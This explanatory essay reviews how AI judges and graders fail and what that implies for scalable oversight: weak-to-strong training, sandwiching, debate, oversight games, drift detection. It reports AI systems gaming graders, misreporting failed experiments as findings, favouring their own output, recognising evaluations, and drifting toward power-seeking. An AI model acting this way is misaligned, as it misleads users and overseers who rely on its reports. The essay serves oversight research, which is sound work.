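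Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) therefore tested whether the ranking survived changes to the program. They weakened Crafty by reducing how far ahead it looked, from 12 plies (single moves by one side) down to 2. Guid and Bratko report in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz, whose scores stood out from the rest, kept their relative rankings at every depth. In repeated samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

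The two researchers later used three stronger programs, which also ranked Capablanca above Euwe and Euwe above Steinitz at every depth. One of these programs, Rybka 3, graded all fourteen champions and ranked them much as Crafty had. But it reversed the order of Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, whose scores were close, and rated Bobby Fischer considerably higher than Crafty had. The scores differed a good deal between programs, so the average loss per move is a poor measure of how well someone played, even where the ranking is stable.

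This is good evidence that Crafty's weakness did not determine the broad ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking is right, because all the programs searched and evaluated positions in broadly the same way and could share a bias toward quiet play. Guid and Bratko caution that Capablanca tended to reach simple positions, in which good moves are easier to find. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* similarly notes that tactical players may accept a worse evaluation to give an opponent problems. It calls Crafty's ability to rank the champions "counterintuitive" and in need of justification.

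### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Rankings are sometimes not enough, as when a company needs to know whether its model gives safe answers 99% of the time or 90%. A judge's score can be far from the true rate, but people can estimate the error by checking a small random sample of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People then check 200 of those answers and pass 89%, while the judge had passed 79% of the same 200. The judge was 10 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 90%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. It measures the judge's bias directly, so on average it gives the true score however biased the judge is, but the small human sample still leaves some uncertainty.

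A refined version applies only part of the correction, choosing the proportion that leaves the least uncertainty. How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge's verdicts can predict a share ρ² of the variance in the labels. Verdicts are cheap, so researchers can collect enough of them to pin that part down almost exactly. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², is all that the human labels have to average out. A given number of labels is therefore as informative as

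1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of only 1.33, while 0.9 gives 5.3. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better when verdicts and labels are both simply right or wrong, unless it also models how they depend on the question.

Their main theorem limits ρ² for a judge that is worse at judging than the model is at the task. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are truly right, and let AG be the share of those answers on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. The theorem states that if

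0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

For example, suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and a judge grades correctly 90% of the time and errs only by marking correct answers wrong. Of every 100 answers, 90 are right. The judge passes 80 of these and fails the other 10, along with the 10 wrong answers.

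| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Truly wrong | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The covariance between verdict and truth is 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.08. The variances are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the truth and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the verdicts. So ρ² = 0.08²/(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.44, which reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.44) = 1.8. A team that would otherwise have needed 400 human labels now needs about 222.

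The table also shows why the saving is so small. This judge passes only correct answers, so there is no doubt about the 80 it passes. But half the answers it fails are also correct. A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes at least as many can't reliably separate the model's mistakes from its own. If this judge wrongly failed only 5 of every 100 answers and made no other errors, the saving would rise to 2.7 times.

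This is also a favourable case. A high rate of agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that passes 90% of this model's answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gets the average score right, but its verdicts have no correlation with the truth and save nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues suggested reporting "balanced agreement", the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The random judge would score 50% on this measure.

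### The saving in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on two benchmarks. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B judged by supplying the answer key. The saving was less than half the labels in every case except when the strongest judges graded Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged by choosing between chatbots' answers, and the saving came close to half the expert labels for some of the six models but never reached half.

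A judge can also report its confidence instead of a plain verdict. Llama-3.1 405B saved more labels on MMLU this way, but still fewer than half the labels when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extended the limit of 2 to such judges under a similar condition.

The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than the task, as it can be when the judge has a reference answer. For example, Omni-Judge, the small mathematics judge, agreed with GPT-5 mini on 92% of GPT-5's answers. That is higher than the 84.5% that GPT-5 mini marked correct, so the theorem's condition does not hold. With GPT-5 mini's marks taken as the truth, however, ρ² is 0.49 and the saving is a factor of 1.96, so falling outside the theorem's condition does not necessarily make a judge much more useful.

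### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt worked on both the theorem and the study of pairwise comparisons. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns how much labeled data is needed for an unbiased score of each system, and a ranking can be correct even if every score is biased, as long as the biases are similar.

Suppose a judge passes a share *p* of a system's right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. A system whose true score is *b* then gets

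score = f + (p − f) × b

If *p* and *f* are the same for every system, the judge's score rises in a straight line with the true score, as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge with *p* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05 would give a system with a true score of 90 a score of 81.5, and a system with a true score of 80 a score of 73. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk, but the order is correct. But if the judge passes only 80% of the better system's right answers, perhaps because their wording is unfamiliar, that system's score falls to 72.5 and the order is reversed.

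A grader's errors affect some systems more than others when it responds to differences other than quality. A new system's outputs may look unlike those the grader was trained on, as Gemini's pictures did for GenEval's detector. Stronger systems may give correct answers in forms that are harder to recognise, which probably contributed to Omni-Judge's misranking. Developers may have trained one system on the grader's scores, or the grader may give higher scores to a particular length or style. When the grader has to supply the answers itself, its errors affect the best systems most.

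Comparing answers in pairs removes only the errors that affect both answers equally. If a judge underrates one system's correct answers, it will also do so in comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model's estimate of that system's strength will be too low.

### Assuming a limit on the judge's error

Researchers who can't get labels for every new system must instead make assumptions about the judge. The simplest is that the judge agrees with the truth at some minimum rate, but under the worst-case rule of Dorner and colleagues, a realistic rate guarantees the correct order only for systems that are far apart.

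Assuming a range for each of the judge's error rates is more informative. Suppose earlier checks suggest that a judge passes between 88% and 92% of any system's right answers and between 3% and 7% of its wrong ones. Solving the equation above for *b* at the extremes of these ranges gives the range of true scores consistent with each judged score.

| Judge's score | Lowest possible true score | Highest possible true score |
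|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| 73 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| 70 | 74.1 | 78.8 |

The system with 75 must be better than the one with 70, because their ranges don't overlap, but it might not be better than the one with 73. This ranking is less definite than a leaderboard, but it shows which differences depend on the judge being equally accurate for every system.

The two methods from 2026 also depend on assumptions. Bradley–Terry rankings reflect accuracy only if a judge's favouritism is small compared with the real differences between systems. The ability predictions in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* depend on *k*, measured on older models, staying the same for newer ones. That assumption worked well for the ordinary models of early 2025 but failed for the reasoning models released in the same months. Checks on past systems are therefore least informative, and new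 human labels most worth paying for, when a new system works differently.

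## What the record implies for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors

A benchmark grader that is weaker than the models it grades gets some rankings wrong. A supervisor's mistakes are more serious because developers use its verdicts to decide how to train a system or what to allow it to do. Research on scalable oversight looks for supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people or models checking them. Since 2022, researchers have tested such methods by having a weaker supervisor oversee a stronger system on tasks where the researchers know the right answers.

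### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. It needs a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that here the experts can catch their mistakes.

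The experiment itself was simpler. It involved no experts, because its multiple-choice questions already had an answer key. Some came from MMLU, which draws on school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though reading such a story takes 15 to 30. They could consult a chat assistant however they liked, for example by asking the same question several times to check its consistency.

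With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only four people per task, each answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task but excluded one, who had scored far higher unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and had beaten the assistant. Excluding them fits the design, since they weren't weaker than the system they were supervising.

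Bowman and colleagues also expected the assistant to know many facts but to be poor at putting them together, which left that part to the participants. Later models reason much better, so a non-expert has less to add. The assistant often made mistakes, but its developers had trained it to be helpful, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with a system that was trying to mislead them.

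### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained this model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the large model could do at its best, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

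PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A large model that copied the small model's answers would have a PGR of 0.

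On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model can already do the task, so the labels only need to indicate which task is meant. They raised the recovered share to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels.

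The method depends on the student disagreeing with its supervisor, and a fixed grader would count every disagreement as an error. If Burns and colleagues had scored GPT-4 against the small model's labels instead of the correct ones, GPT-4 would have lost points wherever it improved on those labels, and a student that copied every label would have had a perfect score.

Weak supervision worked worst for training reward models, where results were much poorer than on the language tasks. The reward model results matter more here because reward models are themselves graders and would do the next round of supervising. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

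"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also acknowledges that its set-up favours the method. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, so it had seen plenty of human-level work on these tasks before its weak supervisor labelled anything. Nobody can supply superhuman examples in the same way. A future model may also be very good at predicting what human supervisors will say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little reason to learn to imitate a small model's errors. The researchers also repeatedly checked their methods against the correct labels during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They couldn't have used such checks to choose a method for a task that nobody can mark.

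*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) later found clearer limits in a test with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, a network from 2012, stopped at different points in its training. PGR was high when the supervisor was nearly as accurate as the student's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. A lower PGR can still come with a larger gain. Recovering 80% of a 5-point gap adds 4 points, while recovering 30% of a 30-point gap adds 9. But the second student ends up 21 points below its ceiling and the first only 1 point below, and a supervisor can't see this shortfall.

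*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on how well the student can do. These bounds depend mainly on the supervisor, which has to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the same analysis, a student trained for too long starts to fit the supervisor's errors. Deciding when to stop training takes trustworthy labels, as it does with overoptimisation.

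### Oversight as a contest

In both experiments, the stronger system was at worst unhelpful. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead treated oversight as a game between a weak overseer and a strong opponent, and asked how often the overseer wins. They used Elo ratings from chess, which work like the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

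Each model has a general rating and a separate one for each oversight game. As the general rating rises, the rating for a game stays flat while the model is very bad at it, then climbs in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered it. How well oversight scales therefore depends on the game. As models get better, a task becomes easier to supervise if overseers improve at it faster than their opponents, and harder if the opponents improve faster.

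Engels and colleagues studied a chain of supervision in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the gap to cross is 400 points and the rules of the game are worth 300 points to the overseer:

| Steps | Overseer's net advantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
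|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | +100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | +167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps are best in this made-up case. With no built-in advantage, extra steps only lower the chance of success, since one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points each both succeed only 6% of the time.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain's predicted success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates were lower still when the overseen system was stronger. They come from curves fitted to results from four artificial games, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry over to real supervision. The differences between the games are more informative because they suggest that the choice of procedure matters a great deal.

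In a debate, a strong model argues for an answer and then against it, or two copies take opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once the other side points it out. Bowman and colleagues note that debate also gives one side an incentive to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can. This makes debate a demanding test, because even a normally helpful model will then produce misleading arguments. Debate's success rate of 51.7% was by far the best of the four methods, but oversight still failed almost half the time.

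### Judges that share the system's mistakes

All of these methods use models to check other models, and a checker is little help with mistakes it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared judges with the models they graded, which ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters, and found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

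A judge can do this even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and two judges each grade 80 of the answers correctly.

| | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Correct verdicts | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with unrelated errors | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80 | 74 |
| Judge that shares many of the model's errors | 6 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 80 | 82 |

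The judges are equally accurate, so a meta-evaluation that reported only agreement with people would rate them the same. But the second judge gives the model 8 more points and misses three times as many of its mistakes. This biases rankings towards models related to the judge, and it is worse for supervision because the supervisor's job is to find those mistakes.

JudgeBench had already shown a version of this when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4o's answers much more accurately than its own. A supervisor from another company may therefore help, but how much depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Developers train on much of the same text and increasingly on one another's outputs, so a difference in developer is weak evidence that two models make different mistakes.

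### Where the record of fixed graders carries over

The benchmark cases show how long such mistakes can last. Each grader kept producing plausible scores after it had stopped grading reliably, and the error was discovered only because someone paid for labels that did not depend on the grader. An AI supervisor that has fallen behind the system it supervises would presumably also keep approving and rejecting as before.

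Finding the error also did not ensure that people fixed it, as BLEU's long survival showed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about companies using AI to do AI research, defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. It distinguishes needed and actual oversight from oversight capacity, which covers expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company with enough capacity may still leave it unused because of cost or negligence. Machine translation researchers had the capacity to replace BLEU for years before they did. A better method of oversight would therefore solve only part of the problem, particularly if using it slowed a company down.

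### Two tied models, 17 points apart

Independent grading can still reveal differences between models that benchmarks rate about equally, as a case from November 2026 shows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch's staff also gave these and four other models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

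An earlier round in October used the same approach. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee would have. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of a checklist that the work satisfied, so 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

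A quick check would miss some of the faults. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up could look sound to a reader who didn't know how the experiment was set up.

The 17-point gap doesn't prove that the index is wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and two models could be equal on those but unequal on open-ended work. Also, with 11 equally weighted tasks, a single task can move an average by up to 9 points, so if the November round was about as small, two or three tasks could account for most of the gap.

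A less innocent explanation is that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to please automatic graders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the model "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", sometimes instead of what the user wanted. He bases this impression on use and other people's reports, and Epoch's scores can't confirm it.

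Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had used one of the models as the grader instead of its staff, it could easily have concluded that the models were ready to take over the work. This failure is more worrying than a wrong ranking, because a company might use such a test to decide how much human checking it can drop.

### Where the comparison breaks down

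A company supervising its own model can switch to a better judge whenever it has one, because it doesn't need to keep scores comparable on a leaderboard. The people who run benchmarks do, which is one of the main reasons that bad graders survived. Even with this freedom, the newest system will often be stronger than any judge that people have had time to learn to trust. Small upgrades to the judge may not help much either, as the comparisons of neighbouring judge models showed.

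Supervisors can also ask questions. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment could press the assistant on anything that looked odd, whereas GenEval's detector had only one picture to work from and BLEU had only one sentence. Supervisors can ask a system to explain a step, or ask another system to criticise it. How much they learn depends on whether the answers are honest and whether the critic has the same blind spots.

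Dividing a task into smaller ones has worked for graders of generated pictures, but it can hide how the parts interact. A supervisor that checked a program one function at a time might find each function harmless and miss the damage they do together.

The remaining difference makes the record look too reassuring. Except in cases of overoptimisation, the graders failed on outputs that were not made to fool them. Nobody designed Gemini's pictures to confuse an object detector, and Google Translate did not reword German sentences to mislead BLEU. A system that stood to gain from fooling its supervisor could deliberately look for the supervisor's errors.

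BLEU, GenEval and Omni-Judge also failed good work from strong systems more often than they passed bad work. Failing good work is unfair to the system but endangers nobody. Approving something harmful is the more serious mistake for a supervisor, and the benchmark record contains less evidence about it. Omni-Judge is a partial exception, because it also passed many answers that a stronger judge rejected.

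The kind of audit that exposed the old graders' errors would also miss rare harms. Those audits looked for average errors of 5 to 18 points, which show up in a few hundred outputs. If a system does something harmful once in 1,000 actions, a random sample of 200 actions has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

### When no one can supply the right answer

Every audit so far has relied on people who could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Raters could see whether there was a suitcase under the table, and Epoch's staff were grading work they do themselves, and do better than the systems they graded. A judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades can save at most half of the human labels, so people still have to provide at least half.

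The mathematicians who audited Omni-Judge were already near the limit of what they could check, since they needed help from language models to settle one of the equivalences. Using that help was safe enough because they could follow the argument once they had it. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, and doubt that people could reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

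Sandwiching gets around this only for research purposes. It looks for procedures that non-experts can follow correctly at the first attempt without experts, and tests them where experts still exist. Expecting a procedure that passes to keep working where there are no experts is an extrapolation. Using fixed graders on later systems involved the same kind of extrapolation, and GenEval's agreement with people in 2023 turned out to be a poor guide to its agreement in 2025. A procedure that stayed accurate over several generations of models, as the gap between supervisor and model widened, would deserve more confidence than one tested once.

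*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight, so it is hard to verify that a method of oversight has worked. It's also unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained with such a method appears to be misbehaving, because the system may be right for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who always defers to the system is no longer overseeing it, but one who always trusts their own impression gives up the benefit of a superhuman system.

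Weaker supervisors will be able to use mechanical checkers for some superhuman work, such as formal proofs, but no such checker exists for advice, research plans and most software.

### A consistent judge in place of a stronger one

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as a model to detect whether the model has changed. This matters because companies keep retraining and adjusting models after testing them, which can make a safe model less safe. The same judge rates answers to the same questions from the model before and after the change. If the judge is too harsh or too lenient, its errors cancel in the comparison as long as they are the same for both versions.

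Kaplan tested the method on two small open models but did not test the claim about weaker judges. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Kaplan trained copies of it on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked them 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources or power than their task required. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

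| Harmful share of the training advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the random variation in such comparisons, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. But a consistent judge can still miss much of what it is meant to detect. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Even with no false positives, it would register a 20-point rise in harmful advice as a rise of about 15 points.

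Two samples from an unchanged model showed no difference, as they should. A judge that approved every answer would also pass that check, so the copies given a known amount of harmful training are better evidence. The main gap in the evidence is that no judge was much weaker than the model it graded. The tested models had 8 and 9 billion parameters, and one of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was far larger.

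The history of fixed graders partly supports the argument and shows where it could fail. BLEU, FID and CLIPScore were all more dependable for tracking one system than for comparing different ones, presumably because the outputs of one system are more alike. But consistent grading did not guarantee a correct comparison. GenEval applied the same rules to Bagel and Gemini and still ranked them in the wrong order, and BLEU often failed to tell newer versions of Google Translate from older ones. If retraining changes how a model words its answers as well as what it will do, the judge's errors may not cancel.

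Kaplan acknowledges that a judge will miss a change that lies wholly within its blind spots. A comparison also needs an earlier version that people already have reason to trust. It can show that a model has become worse since last month, but a new and much stronger model has no such earlier version, and its behaviour may never have been good.

The reasoning results are a different kind of warning, because even a perfect judge would have missed the change in the model. At 75% harmful training, both of Kaplan's AI judges found practically no change with reasoning switched on, and they were right about the answers they saw. But the model had changed, and the difference appeared when Kaplan switched reasoning off.

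The same is true of a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Kaplan's questions averaged 6 out of 7 on a rating of how much they looked like tests. The more test-like questions showed no less drift, but nothing in these experiments gave a model a reason to hide it. Kaplan mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

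Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and measuring a model's internal states instead of relying on its answers. The experiments didn't test either defence against deliberate concealment. In the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice, the internal measures of traits such as honesty and power-seeking had moved more than halfway towards their values after fully harmful training, while the answers with reasoning on had hardly changed. But training on correct advice moved these measures too, so they indicate harm only when compared with those of a harmless version trained in the same way. They also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models usually don't have.
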